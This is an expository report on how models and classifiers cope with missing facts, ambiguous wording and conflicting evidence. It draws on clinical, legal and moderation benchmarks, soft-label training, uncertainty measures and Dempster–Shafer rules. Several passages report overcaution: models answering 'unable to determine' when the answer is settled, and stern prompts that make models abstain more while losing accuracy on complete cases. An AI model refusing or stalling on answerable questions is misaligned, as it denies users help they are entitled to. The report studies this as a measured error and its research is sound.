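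Unlimited data is the hardest condition to meet. A form with 50 fields has 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible patterns of missing answers, and each may need its own prediction. Filling the gaps with the best estimates doesn't remove the difficulty. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction rule then usually has sudden jumps, so it takes more data to learn.

Simulations suggest that a simple change, giving a network a list of which values are missing, can improve its predictions. The simulated cases had 50 measurements each, half of the values were deleted, and the networks were trained on 100,000 cases. The list made predictions markedly better when the chance of deletion depended on the value itself. Among the methods that fill in missing values before predicting, a network that learned both steps together did best.

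Even a perfect average doesn't show the reader that a fact was missing. If the system filled in a value, an explanation of the decision may cite that value as a reason. Systems that return a set of possible labels instead of one need their own adjustments for missing values.

### When the missing fact can't change the answer

In a determinable case the weights don't matter, because every possible value of the missing fact leads to the same label.

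Medical scoring systems make such cases easy to identify. The CHADS₂ score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, define determinability by the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. With a threshold T, a case is determinable if the lowest possible total is at least T or the highest is below T. If the lowest is below T and the highest is at or above it, the case is undeterminable. Their benchmark includes these two patients:

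| | Known | Missing | Possible score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Aged 80, heart failure, no diabetes | Blood pressure history, earlier stroke | 2 to 5 | Yes |
| Patient B | High blood pressure, no heart failure, no diabetes | Age, earlier stroke | 1 to 4 | Undeterminable |

Both files lack two items, but only patient B's gaps matter.

Filling in the missing values would hide this. Suppose 40% of patients like B are 75 or older, 10% have had a stroke, and the two are independent. If the system fills in the most likely value for each item, it will treat B as under 75 with no previous stroke, give a score of 1 and assign the label "not high risk". It would take both guesses as settled, although the chance that both are right is only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

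*ClinDet-Bench* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had already found language models doing this. The study gave eight models short patient descriptions and asked whether each patient met a criterion, with "unable to determine" as one of the options. Each model saw only scoring systems it had already explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules was not the problem. With complete information, the models were almost always right. When information was missing but the answer could still be determined, they were right 80% to 100% of the time. When the answer could not be determined, they were right 11% to 64% of the time, with GPT-5.2 lowest and Llama 4 Maverick highest.

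The researchers had the models reason step by step and traced 102 of 125 wrong answers to the models assuming plausible values for missing items. In one case, the patient had an inflamed pancreas, and the score counts the condition as severe if at least three of eight criteria are met. The description covered four criteria, none of them met, and left out four laboratory values. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing values, noted that three of them would have to be abnormal for a severe result, and answered "not met" anyway.

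Other mistakes were unnecessary abstentions. In one case, the description of a newborn didn't mention muscle tone, but the other items already added up to an Apgar score of 7. A score of 7 or more is normal, and muscle tone could only add points. GPT-5.2 still answered "unable to determine" because an item was missing.

One prompt told the models to answer only if very sure, adding that the user would go to prison over errors. All eight models recognised more undeterminable cases than with the plain prompt, but some also did worse on determinable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 64% to 86% on the undeterminable cases and fell from 81% to 62% on the determinable ones. It had become more cautious in general but no better at identifying which missing information mattered.

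### More facts, same gap

*When to Stop Asking* tests what models rely on to judge whether a case is settled. Watanabe and colleagues built 120 pairs of patients from 15 scoring systems. Each pair has one determinable and one undeterminable case, and the two have similar lengths and the same number of missing items. The model has to pick the one with enough information, so being more cautious overall doesn't improve its result. Guessing would give a 50% error rate.

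They then added one relevant fact to one of the cases without changing the status of either. For example, they gave Patient B's age as 68. That fills one gap, but the possible score still ranges from 1 to 3, and the answer still depends on the stroke history. The table shows how often each model picked the wrong case before and after they added such a fact to the undeterminable case.

| Model | No reasoning: original | No reasoning: fact added | With reasoning: original | With reasoning: fact added |
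|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 52.5% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% | 49.2% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

The added fact raised the error rate for every model, with and without reasoning. Watanabe and colleagues call this coverage bias, meaning that the models treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, errors rose from 2 to 6 in 120 pairs, which could be due to chance.

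Extra length doesn't explain the effect. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one about a mother's osteoarthritis, made models without reasoning less likely to pick the case containing it. Longer padding made this worse, and stretching the determinable case to four times its length raised Qwen3.5-9B's error rate from 37.5% to 80%. Reasoning removed most of the effect of padding, but not the tendency to pick the case with the relevant fact.

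A model might also lean towards B because it estimates how close each case is to an answer, instead of counting facts. Learning that patient B is 68 does bring the case closer to an answer, since it lowers the chance of high risk from 46% to 10% under the assumptions used earlier. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. B would still be the wrong choice, and the difference is important for a patient with an undisclosed stroke.

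The large benefit of reasoning does not necessarily contradict the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that reasoning training makes models abstain less, because the tasks differ. Watanabe and colleagues asked directly which case had enough information, while the models in AbstentionBench received ordinary questions and had to notice the problem themselves. Reasoning seems to help a model check for gaps when the prompt asks it to. The test by Watanabe and colleagues is also narrow, with short synthetic descriptions, explicit rules and no cases on which doctors would disagree.

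### Removing the right answer

In an August 2026 experiment, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues removed the correct answer, rather than a fact, from each of 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams (*When Confidence Fails*). They replaced it with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted a model as abstaining if it chose that option.

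| Model | Abstained | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97% |

(The published figures for LLaMA-3-8B don't quite add up, so its row is approximate.)

Every model chose a wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the five on the original questions, at 83%, yet it abstained about half as often as GPT-4o. Its stated confidence did fall, from 81% to 69%, so it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have caught many of GPT-5's mistakes, even though it rarely abstained.

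The experiment is a weaker test of missing information than it looks, because it removed the correct answer from the options but left the questions intact. The results are better evidence of what models do when no label fits. A doctor who knew the answer would notice that it wasn't on the list, but "insufficient information" wouldn't describe the problem accurately, and "none of the above" would fit better. A model that took the wording literally might reasonably pick the closest remaining option.

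In a separate run, the researchers left the right answer in place and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers count as a failure. But nothing was missing, and accuracy barely changed either, so the models had little reason to become less confident. Offering a way to abstain seems to matter more than wording. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit abstention option increased safe abstention in medical questions far more than altering the question did.

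### Benefit claims with facts withheld

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits, the same area of law as the Michigan cases. They left out one to four critical facts in 56% of the questions. Four AI systems received the relevant statutes and the state's guidance for adjudicators.

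The systems were right in 84% to 90% of complete cases. In incomplete cases they abstained only 15% of the time on average, ranging from 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM to 30% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The systems did worst when only one fact was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM abstained in just 7% of those cases, while GPT-5.2 abstained in 70% of cases with four missing facts.

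The prompt partly explains these low figures, since it told the systems to "provide clear determination". A second prompt told them to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing. GPT-5.2 then abstained on 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. As with the prison warning, some of the improvement came from general caution.

The team's own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better by using a checklist. One step lists the facts that the law requires. Another marks each fact as satisfied, with a quotation from the file, or as unaddressed. A final step reviews those marks and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. The system must treat a fact that the file doesn't mention as unknown, not as a "no". It was right on 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. Doing all three steps in a single pass gave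 83% on complete cases and 75% on incomplete ones, so much of the benefit came from the checklist itself.

The same team designed the method and the test, and created the gaps by removing facts from complete stories, which makes them tidier than the gaps in real files. Colorado also has official guides that spell out which facts matter, while people asking for general legal advice have nothing comparable. *InsufficiencyBench* tests ten leading models on that kind of question, using 202 legal queries annotated by practising attorneys. Half of the models found no more than about 44% of the missing elements. Some hedged on everything, and others answered using made-up facts.

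People who need legal advice often don't know which facts to mention. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The law students included 87% of the key details, and the other students included 68%. In a separate pilot, three language models received consultations with essential details missing. No model told the user about the gap more than 7.3% of the time, and each predicted a verdict outright at least 34% of the time.

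Newer models still have trouble with missing information. Zhang and colleagues prompted ten of them to ask a question whenever a decisive fact was missing. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 at telling complete legal consultations from incomplete ones. Its predictions of the court's verdicts agreed with the real ones at 0.43 without the decisive facts and 0.65 with complete facts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Letting it question a simulated client recovered less than half of the difference.

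## Ambiguous and vague input

An input can contain every relevant fact and still have no clear label, because its wording, or the wording of the rule, fits more than one label. Content moderation produces many such cases because platforms write their rules in ordinary words such as "harmful" and "hateful", which a classifier has to apply to millions of posts.

### Several meanings, or one blurred boundary

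Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. A rule against "harmful" posts could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a post that harms only someone's reputation breaks the rule on just one of those readings. A vague word has one meaning with no sharp boundary. Even if the platform specifies emotional harm, moderators still have to decide whether a cruel joke is harmful enough to remove, because the definition gives no cut-off.

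A platform can fix ambiguity by choosing one meaning and writing it down. Vagueness is harder to fix, because a longer definition settles some borderline posts but leaves others unclear. This report has so far used "ambiguous input" broadly to cover both.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found signs of vagueness in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their choice. They disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputed posts received only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". Workers who labelled one of these posts differently usually highlighted similar words. In 58% of such pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the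 same words. The workers seem to have read the posts alike but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech, although with three votes per post some of the splits could be plain mistakes.

### How a vote erases disagreement

Suppose 100 annotators label a borderline post, 60 choosing "remove" and 40 "keep". Developers commonly train the classifier on the majority label alone. The log loss is then 0.51 if the classifier assigns "remove" a probability of 60%, and 0.01 if it assigns 99%, so training pushes the probability towards 100%. If the developers use all 100 labels instead, the loss is a weighted average over both choices, which is 0.67 at 60%, 1.85 at 99%, and lowest at exactly 60%.

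This overconfidence doesn't depend on memorising the training set. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated against majority labels and still be far too confident on posts that people label differently. A calibration test that uses majority labels won't detect the problem, and temperature scaling on those labels won't correct it.

Hiring more annotators can make the labels reflect opinion less accurately when each label is decided by majority vote. If 60% of people would remove each of 1,000 similar posts, then with one annotator per post, about 600 would be labelled "remove", and a classifier could learn the 60% figure from those labels. With a majority vote among three annotators, about 650 would be labelled "remove", and with 100 annotators, about 970.

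### Two early collections of disagreement

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 photographs, about 51 for each. Participants chose among ten categories, such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". The photographs are only 32 pixels square, so people confuse some of them. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of participants who chose each category for each photograph.

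The researchers trained eight kinds of image network on these shares, known as soft labels, and on ordinary single labels. On 50,000 other photographs, soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut log loss from 0.7 to 0.5. On deliberately unusual examples, such as zebras in the "horse" category, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and log loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right, which would help a reviewer find mistakes.

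Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, did something similar for language. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgments for each of 4,645 items. For most items, the annotator reads a short description and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One description is of a person gliding under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators called this definitely correct and fifty chose "neither". The dataset this item came from, which had five annotators per item, recorded the statement as correct.

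In the two source collections that use this format, the new majority differed from the old label for 25% and 32% of the items. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues had picked items on which only three of the original five annotators agreed. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full collections. Language models of the time matched the majority about 90% of the time where annotators agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. On one collection, giving each answer a probability of one-third would have come closer to the human split than any of the models did.

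### Training on the full record

Newer experiments confirm that soft labels help when there are many votes per item. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10H with majority labels and with soft labels. Soft labels cut the calibration error from 7.0% to 1.9% and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, reduced the error only to 6.0%, so the benefit comes mostly from knowing which photographs people disagree about.

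*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on difficult CIFAR-10H photographs, ChaosNLI and a set of politeness ratings. Soft labels reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' votes by 32% on the photographs, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on the politeness ratings. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its results reach that figure only on the photographs. Accuracy rose from 52% to 55% on ChaosNLI and hardly changed on the other two. The correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose only from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, so the classifier's uncertainty was still a poor guide to which items people disagreed about.

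Few projects can afford 50 or 100 votes per item, but three votes can easily miss a disagreement. A post that divides the public 60 to 40 gets a unanimous verdict from three annotators 28% of the time. For small numbers of votes, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh suggest showing the network one vote at a time, and changing the vote from round to round, instead of using soft labels, which blend the votes into shares. If the vote is drawn at random, the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. In their tests with 5 to 50 votes per photograph, this and similar schemes beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons, though by small margins.

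Moderation datasets with three votes per item give mixed results. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on HateXplain. The third had a separate output for each regular annotator and averaged these outputs.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
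| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to change how they collect labels, because no training method recovered accuracy on the disputed posts. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because they measure agreement with the majority label, which is itself in doubt on a disputed post. The drop in confidence is more interesting, but the main results give confidence only for errors, and a classifier that had become less confident on all posts would show the same drop.

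*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) examines disputed and undisputed cases separately. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them. Training on soft labels moved the classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the classifiers still didn't reliably identify the disputed comments. Some of the improvement apparently came from greater caution on all comments, much like the effect of the stern prompts in the medical and benefits tests.

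The same study tested GPT-5.6 Terra with the annotators' own definition of sexism in the prompt. The definition made the model flag fewer comments that merely discussed gender, but it still flagged too many, including religious advice on modest dress. One would expect this if the word "sexism" is vague as well as ambiguous.

Soft labels can help more when voting removes most of a category. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is about enthymemes, arguments that leave a step unstated. Annotators disagree most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tends to label these as non-arguments. A model trained on soft labels found 71% of them, compared with 61% for a model trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the disagreement data may not explain the whole gain.

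### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

A classifier may give a well-calibrated 60% because it has learned that people split 60 to 40 on such posts, or because it was trained on too few of them to predict the label reliably. A common way to distinguish these causes is to train several classifiers separately, as an ensemble, and compare their predictions.

The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

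entropy H(p) = −(sum over all labels of p × ln p)

It is zero when one label has 100%, and 0.693 when two labels have 50% each. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its average prediction, and it divides exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

Researchers usually interpret the average-entropy part as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement part, or mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the probability of "remove" that two classifiers assign to each of three posts.

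| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% for both of the first two posts. But two predictions of 50% are usually taken to mean a real toss-up, while predictions of 90% and 10% are taken to mean that at least one classifier has something to learn.

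The post that both classifiers score at 99% could be a clear violation. If both learned from majority labels, it could also be the post that split annotators 60 to 40. The entropy of that split is 0.673, but the formula gives 0.056 and no disagreement between the classifiers, because it can only divide the uncertainty that remains after training.

### When uncertainty stops indicating ignorance

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) argue that the split fails on ambiguous questions even if the predictions are honest. Their argument also applies to consistency measures, which score how much a language model's answers vary when it is given the same question several times. Semantic entropy is the best-known example.

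One definition of a model's ignorance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the answers and the probabilities the model assigns them. When only one answer is right, this divergence equals the log loss.

Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. If exactly one of them is right, the model's ignorance is 0.69, because it gave the right answer only 50%. More generally, when entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the model must have some ignorance.

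Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee. A model that assigns 99% probability to one answer has an ignorance of 0.01 if that answer is right and at least 4.6 if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss can't make such confident mistakes often. If its average loss is 0.2 and it is this confident on half of all questions, at most 9% of those confident answers can be wrong. A similar guarantee holds for ensembles. The disagreement part can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so large disagreement implies high entropy, which implies ignorance.

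All of this assumes that there is one right answer. Suppose instead that both answers are equally valid. The model's 50–50 prediction is then exactly right, and its ignorance is zero. The output is the same as before, so no formula that uses only the output can distinguish the two situations. Tomov and colleagues prove this for every possible output. The truth might match the model's probabilities exactly, or it might lie entirely with the answer to which the model gave the lowest probability. Ensembles have the same weakness. If two models each give all their probability to a different answer, their disagreement is as large as possible, yet their 50–50 average is exactly right if both answers are equally valid.

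The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the measures fail in practice. To find out, the researchers needed ambiguous questions with known answer probabilities, so they made two sets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. For a question about an essential component of the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so each answer has a probability of roughly one third.

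They then tested six versions of three open language models. The results below give the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score is also the one on which the model is more ignorant. Guessing gives 0.5. They treated TriviaQA, an ordinary quiz dataset, as having one right answer per question.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
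| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Disagreement among models was one of the best signals of error on TriviaQA, but it did no better than chance on MAQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty measures tended to be higher when the model was less wrong. This makes sense, since a model that has learned all the valid answers will spread its probability over them, and so will appear less certain than a model that has learned only one.

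The definition of ignorance makes the result look more alarming than it is for someone who just wants a correct answer. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked to name a princess in *Frozen* is always right. Tomov and colleagues would still count it as very ignorant, because Wikipedia's counts give Anna a third of the probability. The definition fits well for a moderation classifier that is supposed to reflect a 60–40 split among annotators. Their votes are also a more natural standard for that task than Wikipedia mentions are for questions like the *Frozen* one.

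When a clear question has several right answers, variation in a model's answers can be harmless. Unclear questions cause a different failure. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one with a vital detail removed. An example of the third kind asks which officially recognised Indian language people speak "in that region" without naming the region. Three open models overwhelmingly picked an interpretation and answered when they should have asked what the user meant. If a model picks the same interpretation every time, its answers agree, and a consistency measure gives it a high confidence score even though the question is unclear.

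### Adding an estimate of ambiguity

One response is to estimate ambiguity separately and use it to interpret the uncertainty score. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, first trained a small network to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. They also trained two error predictors, one meant for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, and weighted their outputs by that probability. If a question is judged 70% likely to be ambiguous, the predictor for ambiguous questions gets 70% of the weight and the other gets 30%.

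One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 and 21. The model's answer was acceptable, but the predicted chance of an error based on semantic entropy alone was 74%. A variant of the method that adjusts the score directly for ambiguity cut this to almost zero.

They measured the overall gain with the prediction rejection ratio. It is 0 if withholding the highest-scoring answers removes no more errors than withholding answers at random, and 1 if the score ranks every error above every correct answer. These are the results of the two-predictor method for one model, Qwen3-14B:

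| Uncertainty signals | Questions | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | True ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Six signals combined | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Six signals combined | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The estimate helped a lot when the system had only semantic entropy, but very little when it already had six signals. The direct adjustment did somewhat better on TriviaQA, reaching 0.813 with all six signals.

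The estimate often helped more than the true labels did, even though it isn't very accurate. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, it ranks them correctly about 70% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Another possibility is that the estimate, which is computed from uncertainty scores, contains information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. The result for the weakest signal in the study fits this second explanation. On TriviaQA, the estimate raised that signal's score from 0.204 to 0.568, while the true labels left it at 0.196.

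The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels, and it was tested only on English questions that the models answered from memory. For AmbigQA and TriviaQA, the researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which tends to inflate those scores. The method is still worth trying when a system has a single uncertainty signal that is easy to compute, but it adds little when several signals are available.

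### Leaving contested questions open

*When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Veiga, 2026) argues that some questions have no settled answer, and that a system should say so even if it is confident. The paper considers three treaties on marine biodiversity whose obligations overlap and sometimes conflict. More training data wouldn't remove the conflict, because it lies in the treaties. A language model that picks one reading makes a choice that belongs to human legal actors and presents it as settled law. Small island states and Indigenous communities, which often lack specialised lawyers, are the least able to notice this.

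Nanda and colleagues propose three kinds of output and illustrate them with one scenario. In it, researchers collect marine genetic material using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly on the high seas. A company later develops a product from the data.

- The duty to give notice before collecting is clear, so the system can state it outright.
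- Whether the community is owed a share of the benefits is contested. One treaty requires sharing but doesn't extend to the high seas, and another covers the high seas but leaves its relationship to the first unresolved. The system should present both and mark the question as open.
- The system should also warn that it may have missed something. In a test with 15 legal questions, the best of four models found only 53% of the relevant provisions.

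Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a related argument about judges. In an American insurance dispute, the outcome depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, which answered yes or no depending on the prompt and gave a neat explanation for either answer. A judge would normally weigh the competing definitions and publish reasons that others could challenge on appeal. Courts can also decline to rule on a dispute that has reached them too early, to avoid cutting short an ongoing debate.

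One objection to abstention is that many decisions can't wait. An insurer must either pay for a trampoline accident or refuse, and if a court declined to rule, the refusal would stand. A post stays online while moderators debate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

A system can act on an unclear question while acknowledging that it is unclear. In insurance cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against the insurer that wrote it. This lets them reach a decision while acknowledging that the wording didn't settle the matter. Similarly, a platform could leave borderline posts up, record them as borderline and allow appeals. This default would still favour one side, so someone has to choose and defend it. The legal argument therefore supports disclosing that a question is open much more strongly than it supports withholding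 every decision on it. The system might also return a set of labels when the user can work with more than one answer.

All of this assumes that the system can recognise an open question. Nanda and colleagues give a worked example but do not test whether it can. One practical method, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues credit to Dave Wilner, is to have a model judge each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the post goes to the policy's writers, who can clarify the rule. This catches cases where small changes in the policy's wording alter the verdict, but it would miss a post on which the model makes the same arbitrary choice under every paraphrase.

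## Contradictory evidence

When statements in a file contradict each other, as Michelle Davison's and the former employer's did, a classifier has to combine them into one answer. Some standard methods turn an even split into near certainty.

### Two doctors and a tumour

Dempster–Shafer theory is a method for combining evidence from several sources. Each source divides 100% of "mass" among the possible labels. Unlike ordinary probability, mass can also go to a group of labels, so a doctor who has ruled out only a tumour could put all of it on "meningitis or concussion". Dempster's rule combines two sources as follows:

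combined mass of A = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two sources' masses. K is the conflict, the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y with no label in common. The rule discards the conflicting combinations, and dividing by 1 − K scales the rest back up to 100%.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous counterexample. One doctor gives meningitis 99% and a tumour 1%. Another gives concussion 99% and a tumour 1%. Multiplying their masses gives four products:

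| | Concussion (99%) | Tumour (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (99%) | 98.01%, conflict | 0.99%, conflict |
| Tumour (1%) | 0.99%, conflict | 0.01%, agreement |

K is 99.99%, and only the last product, 0.01%, remains. The rule divides it by 1 − K, which is also 0.01%, so the tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls this result "dictatorial". The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

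Defenders reply that the rule assumes completely reliable sources, which *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) also stresses. If both doctors are infallible, the first has ruled out concussion by giving it 0%, the second has ruled out meningitis in the same way, and only a tumour is left. This reasoning is valid, but few people would treat two doctors who disagree as infallible. If each doctor allows for slight doubt, giving 98% to the favoured illness and 1% to each of the others, the tumour's share falls from 100% to 0.5%.

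Other defenders advise checking the conflict K before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that any limit would be arbitrary, since a limit of 0.70 would accept a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one of 0.7001. But that is true of every cut-off, and a conflict of 0.9999 is not borderline. The rule already calculates K, so a system could report it next to the diagnosis.

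Alternative rules mostly differ in what they do with the conflicting 99.99%. Yager's rule moves it to "any of the three". Smets's version skips the division and leaves the conflicting mass on no label. As *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains, Smets allows for an "open world", in which the true illness may not be on the list. Dubois and Prade's rule gives each conflicting product to the pair of illnesses involved, and proportional redistribution splits it between them according to their masses. Discounting instead moves part of each doctor's mass, here 10%, to "any of the three" to allow for error before applying Dempster's rule.

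| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |
| Discounting, then Dempster | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% on any of the three |
| Yager | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% on any of the three |
| Smets | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% on no label |
| Dubois and Prade | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 98.01% on meningitis or concussion, 1.98% on the other pairs |
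| Proportional redistribution | 49.99% | 49.99% | 0.03% | None |

*DSmT*, an introduction to a rival theory of evidence, favours proportional redistribution and Dubois and Prade's rule for cases with high conflict. Dubois and Prade's rule is more informative because it narrows the dispute to two illnesses and shows that it is unresolved. Proportional redistribution gives a sensible-looking toss-up, but two doctors who agreed that it was a toss-up would produce nearly the same figures, so the result hides the disagreement.

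### Counting one report three times

A system can also overlook a conflict because one side's evidence appears more than once. Suppose a layoff and a resignation are equally likely at first, and the employer's statement makes a resignation four times as likely as a layoff, so the chance of a resignation is 80%. The same statement may also appear in a payroll company's summary and a caseworker's note. Odds from independent reports multiply, so a system that treats these as three independent reports calculates odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a 98.5% chance of a resignation.

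The claimant's own statement then favours a layoff by four to one. This balances the earlier evidence, so the probability of a resignation should be 50%. The system instead divides its earlier odds of 64 to 1 by 4, which leaves 16 to 1, and reports a 94% chance of a resignation.

Reports that share a source can still be partly independent, and those deserve some extra weight. If their errors follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, then k reports count as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, three reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent reports.

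*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether language models adjust for dependence between reports. In each of 2,976 simulated cases, two sources gave three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical copies about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports, enough to raise a 65% probability to 86%. GPT-6 Luna tended to give the reports too little weight. The two accurate models ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, which may explain the difference.

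Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. When reports from one source were independent, this instruction raised the typical error of Opus and Sol from near zero to about 21 percentage points. It made Haiku less accurate on independent reports and more accurate on copies.

Real files rarely show how their reports are related. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people, so the news reports in the prompt were their main evidence. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three copies of it. An "Unsure" option didn't remove the effect. Gemini Pro answered "Unsure" 89% of the time after one report, 41% after three copies, and never after three differently worded reports. The last result isn't clearly a mistake, since differently worded reports might be independent.

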